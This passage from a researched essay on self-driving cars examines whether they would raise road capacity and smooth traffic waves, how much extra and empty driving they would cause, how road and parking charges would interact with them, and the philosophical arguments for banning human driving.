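Giving self-driving cars their own lane would also raise capacity. On a two-lane motorway where two-thirds of the cars drive themselves, the formula gives a total of about 5,140 vehicles an hour if all the traffic mixes. With one lane reserved for self-driving cars, that lane can carry 4,000 and the other 2,000, for a total of 6,000. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) simulated traffic with one reserved lane and found a maximum flow of 3,400 vehicles an hour per lane when 90% of the vehicles were self-driving. The gain depends on having enough self-driving cars to fill the reserved lane.

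### Stop-and-go waves

Motorway traffic sometimes slows to a crawl and then speeds up again without a crash or roadworks. In dense traffic, this can start when one driver brakes slightly. The driver behind reacts late and has to brake a little harder, and so does the next, until someone far back comes to a stop. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

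Whether a wave grows depends on how each car responds to the one ahead. If every car in a line of 100 makes the changes in speed 1% larger, they will be about 2.7 times as large by the end of the line. If every car makes them 1% smaller, they will shrink by almost two-thirds. Engineers call a line of cars "string stable" if changes in speed shrink as they pass along it.

One car can break up a wave by driving steadily at the average speed of the traffic. It lets a gap open when the car in front accelerates. When the car in front slows again, the gap closes, and neither the steady car nor the cars behind it have to brake much.

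*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. The researchers told the drivers to behave as if in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared within a few minutes in every run, although nothing was blocking the track. The researchers then changed how one car controlled its speed, while a person continued to steer it.

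| How the test car controlled its speed | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Vehicles per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software given a target speed | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained human driver given a target speed | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Software that estimated the speed itself | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

These measured results for all the cars on the track compare the period when the wave first appeared with the best period with the control software on. The drop in braking is striking, but the change in capacity is much less convincing, since flow fell slightly in one of the three runs. In the run with the 14% gain, flow was highest after the researchers had switched the software off, perhaps because the drivers had become better at following closely.

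The target speed mattered a lot. In that run, the software worked best at 7.5 metres per second, or about 17 mph. When the researchers raised the target to 8 metres per second, it was faster than the traffic, and the wave came back. A human driver also smoothed the wave fairly well, so the method does not strictly need a self-driving car, though few commuters would want to drive that way every morning.

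A small track exaggerates stop-and-go waves. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) reports that waves on ring roads were about ten times as frequent per mile as those on real motorways. Drivers on a real road can also change lanes.

### The test near Nashville

The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities, tested the idea on a real motorway in November 2022. Over five days it ran 100 specially equipped Nissan cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. A central computer used live traffic data to choose target speeds and sent them to the cars over the mobile phone network. Software in each car adjusted its cruise control, as *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* explains. Cameras on poles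 along 4.2 miles of the road recorded the surrounding traffic.

The clearest published measurement is in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which studied a single Toyota that used its own controller during the morning rush hour on 16 November. As it drove through a traffic wave, the variance in speed was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 metres behind it than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead.

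The effect lasted only about 600 metres behind the Toyota before speeds began to swing again. Across all cars up to 1,400 metres behind, the variance was 5% higher than in front. That would fit the idea that a road needs a steady car every few hundred metres. But the analysis covers only one car and one wave, and it measures how smoothly traffic moved, not how many cars got through.

According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page, the experiment showed that controlled cars can smooth stop-and-go waves when they make up about 5% of traffic. Hayat and colleagues had expected controlled cars to make up only 1–3% of traffic on the day of the experiment. Ji and colleagues list a field test in which several controlled cars cut carbon dioxide emissions by 12–16%.

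The benefit for capacity is probably small. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) reports simulations, run before the test to compare possible controllers, in which controlled cars made up 4% of traffic. In congested conditions, the controller designed for low speeds cut fuel use per mile by 18–23% but raised the number of cars getting through by only 2–3%.

More recent work supports this. Ji and colleagues used nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the Nashville cameras to reconstruct more than 500,000 trips. They then calculated how much each trip's emissions would have fallen if the vehicle had driven more smoothly but taken the same total time. Average carbon dioxide emissions would have fallen by 10–14%, depending on the lane, and the savings for heavy trucks would have been two to three times those for cars. Because travel time was fixed, the study provides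 no evidence that smoother driving would shorten trips.

Smoothing traffic waves is hard in practice, partly because absorbing a large wave can take a gap of up to 0.2 miles. In earlier field tests, other drivers moved into such gaps or tailgated the car that left them. Ji and colleagues limited the gap to 0.1 miles. On the worst days, when a crash or similar incident closed several lanes, the calculated saving from smoothing was only 2.5%.

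If a few automated cars in every hundred can smooth traffic flow, this benefit will arrive long before people stop driving. That is a reason to improve cruise control now, but it gives little reason to ban human driving. A ban could still help by removing drivers who cut into the gaps between automated cars.

### When automation makes waves worse

Automation alone does not smooth traffic. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), Gunter, Janssen and colleagues road-tested a 2015 electric car with ordinary adaptive cruise control. They fitted a model to its behaviour at the shortest and longest following distances. In both cases, a line of such cars would amplify some disturbances, though a line of moderate length could still dampen others.

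The study covered only one car, and its cruise control is now more than ten years old. But Lyu and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer data. They calculated how a disturbance would pass along a line of 100 vehicles. At 22 mph, speed changes grew to as much as 3.5 times their original size in the less stable lines, which had many automated cars in a row. At 45 mph they grew to about 1.4 times their original size, and at 67 mph they hardly grew at all.

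A 3.5-fold increase over 100 vehicles is only about 1.3% per vehicle. A passenger would not notice it, and a test with two or three cars could easily miss it. The speed changes that caused the trouble also took about a minute or longer to rise and fall, which makes them even harder to detect in a short trial.

The gain in capacity in the mixed-traffic calculation comes entirely from self-driving cars following one another, the same pairs that amplified waves in Lyu and colleagues' results. In their simulations, groups of automated cars raised the peak flow at higher speeds, but flow fell more sharply once the road became too full. Leaving a longer gap would not necessarily fix this. The software has to respond better to changes in speed, and messages from cars further ahead should make that easier.

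To get the extra capacity, a government would therefore have to set a standard for how cars behave in long lines, not just require them to be self-driving.

### Junctions without traffic lights

On most city streets, junctions limit traffic more than the lanes between them do. At a traffic light, crossing streams of traffic take turns using the same patch of road. Each switch typically wastes 5 to 8 seconds, according to Tachet, Santi and colleagues in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*.

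Suppose two roads share a traffic light with a 90-second cycle, and 6 seconds are lost each time the light changes. Each road gets 39 seconds of green, so a lane that could otherwise carry 2,000 vehicles an hour carries about 870. Self-driving cars could increase that number without a new kind of junction if they crossed the stop line at shorter intervals when the light turned green.

It is hard to tell whether they do so today. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) warns that Waymo's published data smooth out the cars' movements, which may distort the headways of cars setting off from a light. In the test of Autoware, the software usually started moving about 2 seconds after the vehicle ahead did, which is at the slow end of what the researchers considered normal.

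If every car drove itself, a city could remove its traffic lights. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes a way to do this that the computer scientists Dresner and Stone proposed in 2008. An approaching car sends a request to a computer that manages the junction. The computer simulates the car's path and checks it for conflicts with confirmed reservations. If the path is clear, the car gets a reservation for a particular space at a particular time and adjusts its speed to arrive on schedule. If not, the car sends another request later.

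In Dresner and Stone's simulations, delays were drastically lower than with traffic lights when every car was self-driving and traffic was balanced between the roads. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) repeats both conditions in its account of the system. Many real junctions don't satisfy the second condition because they connect a busy main road to a quiet side street.

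Tachet and colleagues used queueing theory to study a similar system in which each car gets a time slot. Their main model has two single-lane roads that cross, with all the cars going straight. Cars from the same road can follow each other closely, but a car from the other road needs a longer gap so it could stop if something went wrong. Switching between roads takes about 1.5 seconds, compared with 5 to 8 seconds at a traffic light.

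The order in which cars cross the junction strongly affects its capacity. If the computer lets them through in order of arrival, delays fall but capacity is barely higher than with a traffic light, because the junction keeps switching between roads. If it groups several cars from the same road together, capacity approaches twice that of the light. Some cars have to slow down and wait for their group, but the average delay still falls. In MIT News, Paolo Santi, one of the researchers, attributes the gain to a steadier flow at a medium speed rather than to faster cars.

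This doubling is a theoretical result. The researchers compared their design with a traffic light on a fixed cycle. Many modern signals respond to traffic, so the gain over a good modern signal would be smaller. The researchers also did not model a whole network, where a junction that lets through twice as many cars may just fill the next one. Results from other designs are hard to compare. A survey, *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), concluded that the field still needed to agree on a standard test.

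Human drivers are a serious obstacle to this kind of junction. A person cannot reliably reach a particular point within a fraction of a second, and an old car cannot send a request for a slot. If 1,000 cars an hour use a junction and 5% of them have human drivers, a human driver arrives every 72 seconds on average. The junction would have to keep its lights and clear a path about as often as an ordinary signal changes. The case for removing the last few human drivers is stronger here than on the motorway, because better cruise control would not solve the problem.

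But a ban on human-driven cars would not remove pedestrians and cyclists, whom Tachet and colleagues' main model leaves out. A pedestrian needs perhaps 10 or 15 seconds to cross a wide street, far longer than the gaps between cars scheduled to cross each other's paths. If a person stepped out unexpectedly, the nearest car would have to brake and miss its slot, and the computer would have to reschedule the cars behind it.

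The city could give pedestrians a button that books a crossing, which would bring back something much like a red light. If all the cars stopped for 15 seconds in every minute, the junction would lose a quarter of its capacity, and a system that could otherwise carry twice as much traffic as a signal would carry only one and a half times as much. Cyclists on the road would need slots too, though they are slower than cars and their speed is harder to predict.

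Pedestrians and cyclists are most common in city centres, where traffic is often worst. Junctions without lights would probably work best on wide suburban roads with few pedestrians, and a city could keep its signals everywhere else.

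## How self-driving cars change the amount of traffic

A road that can carry more cars will have shorter queues only if traffic doesn't grow to fill it. Self-driving cars would probably increase traffic, because people would travel more and because the cars can travel with nobody in them. Planners call the first effect induced travel, meaning extra travel because travelling has become faster, cheaper or easier.

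### Why travel would rise

Self-driving cars would tend to lengthen commutes, because people could sleep or work on the way. Suppose a 15-mile commute takes half an hour and uses $3 of energy and wear, and the driver would pay $15 an hour to avoid driving. The trip costs $10.50 in all, including $7.50 for the driver's time. If being able to sleep or work halved the cost of the time, the total would fall to $6.75, and the same person could live about 23 miles from work for the original $10.50. Commutes would lengthen slowly, because people would have to move house or change jobs first.

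The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that when a road gets much bigger, people may change their route, departure time, means of transport or destination, or travel more often. Changing route or departure time mostly moves existing traffic around, while the other changes can add to it.

Unlike wider roads, self-driving cars would also add trips by people who can't drive today, such as many older and disabled people and anyone who has been drinking. Much of this new travel would be beneficial, but it would still take up road space.

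A self-driving car can make trips without its owner, such as driving home to avoid a parking fee, collecting a child from school or fetching the shopping. Owners have little reason to avoid these trips when they don't have to sit through them.

Ride-hailing in New York is a partial precedent. *Emissions from NYC For Hire Vehicle FHV Industry* reports that the for-hire sector's mileage rose 129% between 2010 and 2018. It cites the analyst Bruce Schaller, who argues that most of the trips would otherwise have been made by public transport, on foot or by bike. According to a New York City report, the companies put so many cars on the road to keep waiting times low that drivers spent over 40% of their working time driving around without passengers.

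### The chauffeur experiments

Almost nobody owns a self-driving car, so researchers have had to simulate owning one. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (2022), Harb, Malik and colleagues gave 43 households around Sacramento, California, a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. The chauffeur drove one of the household's own cars and could run errands alone. The household still paid for fuel, parking and tolls. Thirty-four households had the service for one week and nine had it for two.

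The researchers tracked the cars by GPS and the adults through a phone app during the chauffeur weeks and for a week before and after. They also had a week of travel records for each household from a 2018 regional survey.

With a chauffeur, the households' vehicle miles rose by 60%. Trips with only the chauffeur in the car accounted for 47.5% of the increase. Most of those empty miles were spent going to pick someone up or returning home, in some cases because parking in central Sacramento was scarce and expensive. Errands made up 13%.

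| Households | Change in vehicle miles | Change without empty trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | +60% | +33% |
| Older people | +121% | +101% |
| People living alone | +113% | +58% |
| Families with children | +18% | −10% |
| Under 127 miles a week before | +137% | +110% |
| Over 243 miles a week before | +27% | +5% |

Excluding trips the chauffeurs made alone, the total number of trips by all means of transport barely changed, but the average trip was 17% longer. Trips on public transport fell by 71% and bike trips by 37%. Walking fell by 13%, which could be due to chance.

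The study's worst result for traffic came from a household that included an older person and someone whose disability prevented them from driving. Its vehicle miles rose by 700%, but it probably also benefited the most. The disabled person had travelled about 200 miles a week by public transport and now travelled about 350 by car, with a commute that took half as long.

The sample was small and unusual. Harb and colleagues invited 862 households, and those who accepted were richer and far better educated than the region as a whole. Two-thirds of participants said they could not wait for self-driving cars. Having a chauffeur for a week was also a novelty, and a third of participants said they moved some activities into that week. The researchers found no significant difference between the weeks before and after, or between those weeks and the 2018 survey, which suggests that this did not distort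 the result much. Without trips that started or ended outside the region, the increase was 44% instead of 60%.

Other limits of the study lowered its result. Seventy percent of participants said they would have used a real self-driving car more. Some felt awkward about sending a chauffeur on trivial errands, and one cancelled a late-night trip because she wanted the chauffeur early the next morning. The study also excluded households without a car.

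Six of the nine households that had the chauffeured car for two weeks drove less in the second week, but one-off events such as a trip to San Francisco explain most of the difference, so it is unclear whether the novelty wore off. *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, an earlier pilot with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, found that mileage in the chauffeured car rose by 82%, compared with 114% in Sacramento.

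The biggest problem with applying the 60% figure to a whole city is that only a few households had chauffeurs at any one time. If every commuter in Sacramento sent a car home at nine in the morning, traffic would be slower and people would make fewer trips. The experiment measures how much more people want to travel at today's traffic speeds, but not how much they would travel once everyone else had a self-driving car too, or whether they would move further from work. Harb and colleagues report that earlier modelling studies estimated increases in vehicle miles from 1% to 79%.

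### Empty miles in Waymo's California service

Empty driving by robotaxis can be measured directly because California requires Waymo to report its miles in three categories: waiting for a request or repositioning, driving to a pick-up, and carrying passengers. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses these reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 86.3 million miles and 13.8 million trips. The cars carried passengers for 53.6% of those miles. For each trip, they drove about 3.4 miles with a passenger and 2.9 without.

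The service became more efficient as it grew. In its first month, its cars carried a passenger for only 36% of their miles. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8 by the end of 2025, and the average wait between trips fell to about 18 minutes. But the share of miles with a passenger stayed at 55–57% from the middle of 2025. It then fell to about 52% in the third quarter of 2026, according to more recent state figures that Hubbard analysed.

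In Streetsblog's *Why, Robot*, Abdelhalim suggests that one reason for the plateau is that robotaxis have to spread out across the city from a depot, while Uber and Lyft drivers start from home and are already spread out. A bigger fleet also means more cars to send out.

The effect on traffic depends on what the robotaxi replaces. If a robotaxi has a passenger for 53.6% of its miles, it drives 1.87 miles for every mile with a passenger. A private car drives about one, because its driver is usually travelling somewhere, except when circling for parking or giving other people lifts. A person who switches from their own car to a robotaxi therefore adds almost 90% to the miles driven for their trips. Someone who switches from Uber changes little, because ride-hail cars already drive more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger, according to an estimate Abdelhalim cites. Someone who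 switches from a bus adds 1.87 miles of driving for every mile they travel, because the bus still runs.

Privately owned self-driving cars might drive a smaller share of their miles empty than self-driving taxis. In a Sacramento experiment that used chauffeurs to simulate private self-driving cars, trips with only the chauffeur aboard made up 18% of all vehicle miles. A ban on human driving would presumably lead to a mixture of private cars and taxis, but nobody knows how many people would still want to own a car.

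### Whether Waymos run empty more than Uber and Lyft cars

In July 2026, Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* said that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. The figure comes from a report by a transport research programme at Hunter College and Open Plans, a New York advocacy group that shares a parent company with Streetsblog.

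Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, which did not measure time, reports that Waymo drives 1.71 miles in total for each passenger mile, 14.8% more than the 1.49 driven by New York's Uber and Lyft cars. Those totals include the passenger mile itself, so Waymo drives 0.71 empty miles per passenger mile and the Uber and Lyft cars drive 0.49. Waymo therefore drives 45% more empty miles, and the article understated the gap.

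A more serious problem with the comparison is that the Waymo figure comes from California and the Uber and Lyft figure from New York. In Streetsblog's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), Arielle Fleisher of Waymo replied that empty driving depends on how close together customers are, so a car in New York would travel less far to reach its next one. She estimated that roughly 40% of driving is empty, both for ride-hailing in general and for self-driving fleets. That fits Abdelhalim's comparison and suggests that Waymo and its rivals do about the same share of their driving empty in similar places. A fair test would need figures for both from the same city and period.

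Waymo also replied, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026), that the share of driving its cars did empty in California was falling and that it would never replace New York's whole for-hire fleet. The empty share then rose in the third quarter. The second claim is reasonable for the next few years but does not apply to a city where every car drives itself.

Fleisher also argues that Waymo has a strong incentive to cut empty miles because it pays for them, whereas Uber and Lyft drivers pay for their own. That is true, but Waymo also wants short waiting times, which require spare cars nearby.

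Parking may matter more than either point. Open Plans estimates that Waymo's cars in California spend 58% of their waiting time parked. If they could park for only 33% of it, their empty miles would rise by 37%. Kerb space is scarce in New York, so the advantage of having customers closer by could disappear. Waymo and its critics agree on this but disagree over whether the city should provide kerb space for the cars.

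The Hunter College researchers later retracted the report's safety comparison between Waymo and New York's for-hire drivers because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). The note does not mention the mileage findings, and the current summary, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, still predicts more traffic.

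### Whether traffic grows to fill the new capacity

The best-known evidence on induced travel concerns new roads. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) compared American cities and found that a city with 10% more lane-miles of interstate motorway ends up with about 10% more driving on them. The increase is probably slightly smaller for other kinds of road. The extra traffic came from residents driving more, from commercial vehicles and from people moving to the area, and little of it had moved from other roads. A later study by Kent Hymel also found a proportional increase, according to City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*.

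Congestion keeps some people off the road. When a new lane shortens the queue, some of them come back, and they keep coming until driving is about as unpleasant as before.

Nobody has tested whether this law holds for capacity gained through automation, because no road has yet gained much that way. The same response seems likely, since a commuter whose trip drops from 30 minutes to 20 doesn't care whether the cause is a new lane or shorter gaps between cars. But automation also differs from road building in ways that could make the response larger or smaller.

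Some of the traffic growth that Duranton and Turner measured came from migration. If automation raised road capacity in every city at once, no city would gain an advantage over the others, so migration between them would add less to national traffic.

Unlike a new lane, a self-driving car can make sitting in traffic more pleasant. A 20-minute delay spent watching a film may bother people no more than a 10-minute delay at the wheel does now. Traffic could therefore grow until delays are longer than they were before self-driving cars. I expect this to matter more than the migration effect, though there is no data to settle it.

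Models also give conflicting results. *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (2025) cites studies in which self-driving cars relieve congestion and others in which they increase travel, and notes that such work often leaves out how travellers respond.

In theory, extra road capacity can leave commuters worse off. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes commuters who choose between ordinary cars and shared self-driving cars, which use road space more efficiently. Widening the bottleneck saves everyone time, but ordinary drivers value that time more, so some people switch back to ordinary cars. Those cars take up more room, and under some conditions the loss from switching outweighs the gain from widening. A ban on human driving would prevent this problem, since nobody could switch back.

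### A worked example of delay

In the standard delay formula, delay rises with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity, so the effect of self-driving cars on congestion depends heavily on how much travel grows. When traffic equals capacity, a trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road takes 23 minutes, a delay of 3 minutes. If closer following raises capacity by 50% and traffic stays the same, the delay falls to about 36 seconds, but if traffic also grows by 50%, the delay returns to 3 minutes.

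| Growth in travel | Volume ÷ capacity | Delay | Change in delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.67 | 0.6 minutes | −80% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.2 minutes | −59% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.0 minutes | None |
| 80% | 1.20 | 6.2 minutes | +107% |

Under Duranton and Turner's law, traffic would grow by 50%, returning delays to their original level. The road would still be more useful than before, because it would carry 50% more trips.

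In the Sacramento results, delay would increase by 29% if travel grew by 60%, but fall by 38% if travel grew by only 33%, the figure without empty trips. On these numbers, whether automation makes congestion better or worse depends on empty trips.

The formula is only a rough guide, especially in cities. *Innovations in Travel Demand Modeling, Volume 2* reports that the ratio of traffic to capacity explained only about 30% of the variation in speeds on a set of main streets with traffic lights. The formula also doesn't account for how long the rush hour lasts. If 20% more cars arrive than a road can carry, the extra cars join a queue. After an hour, the last car to arrive would wait 12 minutes and the average wait would be 6 minutes, close to the formula's answer. If the overload lasted two hours, the average wait would be 12 minutes.

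### Charging for the use of roads

The main remedy that economists propose is to charge for driving where and when roads are busy. A driver who joins a full road notices their own delay but not the delay they cause everyone else. In the standard formula, the second is always four times the first, because of the fourth power:

delay caused to others = free-flow time × 0.6 × (volume ÷ capacity)⁴

On the full road in the example, each driver loses 3 minutes and delays other people by a total of 12 minutes. If people value their time at $15 an hour, the right charge is $3, or 20 cents a mile for a 15-mile trip. When the same road is half full, the charge would be about 1 cent a mile, and when traffic is 20% over capacity, it would be 41 cents. A charge per mile that varied by place and time would therefore be almost nothing at night and high in the rush hour. Self-driving cars already record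 where they are, so they would be easy to bill, although private owners might object to handing over a log of every trip.

A per-mile charge would also apply to empty cars, which have no passengers to be put off by delays. It would give robotaxi companies a stronger reason to park their cars between rides, and some owners would combine errands or skip them.

But a charge set at the right level for congestion might not stop commuters from sending their cars home to avoid paying for parking. Suppose that parking downtown costs $15 a day and home is 5 miles away. Sending the car home and calling it back adds 10 empty miles, which cost about $2 at 20 cents a mile for energy and wear. A congestion charge of 20 cents a mile raises that to $4, still far less than parking. The charge would have to reach $1.30 a mile before sending the car home cost as much as parking.

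A city could charge more for empty miles or ban them in busy areas, and Harb and colleagues recommend considering both. Either rule would be awkward to enforce. The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball, interviewed by UC Santa Cruz, points out that a law against driving around without a passenger would have to allow for a car that is picking up a parcel. A flat charge on every mile avoids this problem. Enforcement is easier for taxi fleets because the companies already record when each ride begins and ends. A report commissioned by the New York City Council proposed charging ride-hail companies for the time their cars spend in Manhattan without a paying passenger, which would also cover cars standing still in a traffic lane.

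Harb and colleagues want allowances for older, disabled and poorer people, who have the most to gain from self-driving cars. They also advise governments to set the charges before many people own the cars. That seems right, since a family that has already moved 40 miles from work will resist a charge much more than a family still deciding where to live.

### The evidence from New York

New York introduced the first congestion charge in the United States in January 2025. Most car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times, and $2.25 overnight. In the first year, 27 million (11%) fewer vehicles entered the zone, according to the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit*.

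Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to compare New York with other large American cities. They estimate that New York's congestion charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back once they learned that the roads were faster. This effect is called induced travel, and most of the gain remained despite it. Unlike a new lane, a charge still deters drivers after congestion eases.

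Speeds also rose outside the zone, by 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of drivers were going to, from or through it. Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality, spending in shops or the number of people on foot.

Other measures are less favorable. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that the city's speed indicator for yellow taxis has fallen to 6.5 mph, the lowest in its open records, while state figures show speeds in the zone up 4% in 2025. These figures compare the zone with its own past, whereas Cook and colleagues estimate what would have happened without the charge, and traffic can be slower than last year but still faster than it would have been without the charge. The 11% estimate is the better measure of the charge's effect, provided that the other cities are a fair comparison.

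The charge's effect on the number of vehicles entering the zone shows no sign of wearing off. SparkyData found that weekday entries between March and mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than a year before. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, but entries by taxis and ride-hail cars rose by 2% and now make up more than a third of the total. Taxis and ride-hail cars don't pay the $9 charge. Instead, their passengers pay 75 cents a trip in a taxi and $1.50 in an Uber or Lyft.

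That exception would be a serious gap if robotaxis came to New York under the same rules, because a robotaxi charged only for passenger trips could circle empty for hours without paying. Similarly, the owner of a private self-driving car could pay the $9 daily charge and leave the car driving around the zone all day. New York's experience is good evidence that drivers respond to prices, but a city full of self-driving cars would need to charge by distance or time.

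New York's streets became faster under a road charge, while people still drove practically all the cars. A city that mainly wants less congestion can charge for its roads now, without waiting for automation or banning anyone from driving. Introducing a charge is politically difficult, though. The board of New York's transport authority had approved a $15 charge, but the state paused the scheme for months before starting it at $9.

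### Parking charges and shared rides

Cities have long used expensive parking to discourage driving. With self-driving cars, it could increase driving instead, because people could send their cars home empty to avoid paying. This happened in a Sacramento experiment that used chauffeurs to simulate self-driving cars, when people sent the chauffeur home. If parking were free, however, robotaxis would fill the kerb.

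A study that Waymo commissioned from two University of California campuses found that letting its cars park at the kerb between rides cut their empty miles by more than 60%. In Streetsblog's *Op-Ed* (2026), the transport advocate Chris Kucera objects that the study simulated about 1,700 cars and compared kerb parking with a parking ban that San Francisco does not have. Kucera would let the cars park but make Waymo pay. A modest fee would probably cost the company less than driving around, so it could both reduce empty miles and raise money. Parking fees and per-mile charges have to be set together, because a car's owner will have it park or drive around, whichever is cheaper.

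Shared rides could in principle reduce traffic more. If a robotaxi drives 1.87 miles for each mile with a passenger, carrying two separate parties at once would reduce that to about 0.93 miles per party before detours, slightly less than if each drove its own car. But Waymo's trips in California carried an average of 1.4 passengers, which Abdelhalim takes as a sign that few people want to share, and he cites research suggesting that automation is unlikely to change their minds. A charge per mile would give people a reason to share, since two parties in one car could split it.

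## The moral arguments over banning human driving

Philosophers and lawyers who write about a ban usually assume that self-driving cars have already become safer than human drivers, affordable and easy to get, and ask whether that would justify making everyone use them. They disagree mainly about how much a person may endanger others in order to drive, and about whether a government may intervene when each driver's share of the danger is tiny.

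### Counting lives

The law professor Michael Dorf made the simplest case for a ban in 2016, in Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*. He argued that once self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a ban would save many lives and prevent an even greater number of serious injuries. He weighed these benefits against the pleasure of driving and the anxiety of people who would be frightened in a self-driving car. He took the anxiety more seriously, since governments let people who are afraid of flying drive instead, even though flying is safer. But he thought that saving tens of thousands of lives a year would clearly outweigh both concerns.

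Dorf asks whether a ban would be justified if self-driving cars were ten, a hundred or a thousand times safer. Making all driving ten times safer would prevent 90 of every 100 current road deaths, so making it a hundred or a thousand times safer could prevent at most 10 more.

Dorf also doubts that adding up costs and benefits is enough. American law lets people skydive, climb mountains and buy a car that is less safe than a Volvo. It generally requires only that products be "safe enough". But he argues that this standard rises as technology improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, but nobody today would defend selling a car without them, even though drivers could still signal by hand.

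A government that cared only about saving lives would have to go much further than banning human driving. It could, for example, cut motorway speed limits to 30 mph. Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, cites the philosopher Norcross's point that much lower limits would prevent deaths but that people won't give up that much convenience. Supporters of a ban therefore have to explain how it differs from much lower speed limits. They usually answer that self-driving cars would take people to the same places in about the same time, so people would give up very little for the extra safety.

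### The drunk robot

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, base their case on the danger to other people. They think individuals arguably have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to endanger people who have not agreed to it. They argue that selling self-driving cars is unethical as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should be illegal once the cars put third parties at less risk. Anyone who took the wheel would then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because replacing the software with a human driver would make the car more dangerous to others, just as it would if the software were drunk.

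Sparrow and Howard consider the objection that speed limiters would also save many lives, yet the public has never demanded them. They reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, while a self-driving car frees them from a chore, so other people will have little sympathy for anyone who refuses one. That may be a good prediction about people who find driving tedious, but a ban would take away far more than a speed limiter does from someone who enjoys it.

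Sparrow and Howard also note that a self-driving car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers, because a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes. Making careful drivers use such a car would increase their risk for the benefit of others. A utilitarian, who judges policies by their total effects, could accept this. A follower of Kant, who thinks that nobody should be used merely as a means to other people's ends, might insist that the cars first become safer than even the best driver. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close the gap quickly, and they think governments should reason like utilitarians about public health in any case.

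Despite their conclusion, they doubt that any government could win support for a complete ban while people still own and love older cars. They think it more likely that lawmakers will require new cars to have no manual option, or will forbid people to drive a car manually if it can drive itself. The second rule would, oddly, stop someone who bought a self-driving car from driving it manually while letting a neighbour go on driving a twenty-year-old pickup.

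### The argument from drunk driving

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, develop the comparison with drunk driving into a full argument. They think driving oneself will become wrong when four conditions hold:

1. Self-driving cars are as easy to get as ordinary cars.
2. They cost about the same.
3. They are about as effective and reliable for the purposes people use cars for.
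4. They put other people at less risk of death and injury.

Their argument depends on the principle that if two ways of doing something are equally available, work about as well and cost about the same, a person must not choose the one that is significantly more dangerous to others. They would count even 5 or 10% more risk across a large population as significant.

Bhargava and Berkey argue that this principle explains what is wrong with drunk driving. Staying sober can be a nuisance, since someone has to be the designated driver or wait for hours before going home, but hardly anyone thinks that excuses driving drunk. If people must accept some inconvenience to avoid endangering others, they should also accept switching to self-driving cars, which involves almost none. Some people would lose the pleasure of driving, but Bhargava and Berkey consider this a modest loss and no better an excuse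 than the pleasure of drinking. People who love driving could still do it on race tracks and private roads, just as drinkers can drink when they don't need to drive.

The principle is less demanding than it might seem. It would rule out driving a Hummer among pedestrians when a smaller car would serve just as well, but not large SUVs in general, since they carry more and protect the people inside. Nor does it require anyone to take the bus, because buses are often slower, more crowded and less private than cars.

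The third condition is far from being met. Bhargava and Berkey mean Level 5 cars, which nobody sells. Waymo's record is good evidence for the fourth condition, but only on the city streets where its cars operate. The second condition depends on prices that carmakers have not yet set.

How bad human driving would be compared with drunk driving depends on whether one compares the risks by ratio or by difference. Suppose a drunk driver is five times as dangerous as a sober one, and a sober driver is five times as dangerous as a self-driving car. The ratios are the same. But if the sober driver's risk is 1, driving drunk adds 4, while driving sober instead of using a self-driving car adds only 0.8.

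Bhargava and Berkey accept that the amounts may differ, but say their case requires only a significant risk that people could easily avoid. That seems right, but given these numbers, sober driving would be a much smaller wrong than drunk driving, and punishing it as severely would be hard to justify.

### Vaccination and the step to a law

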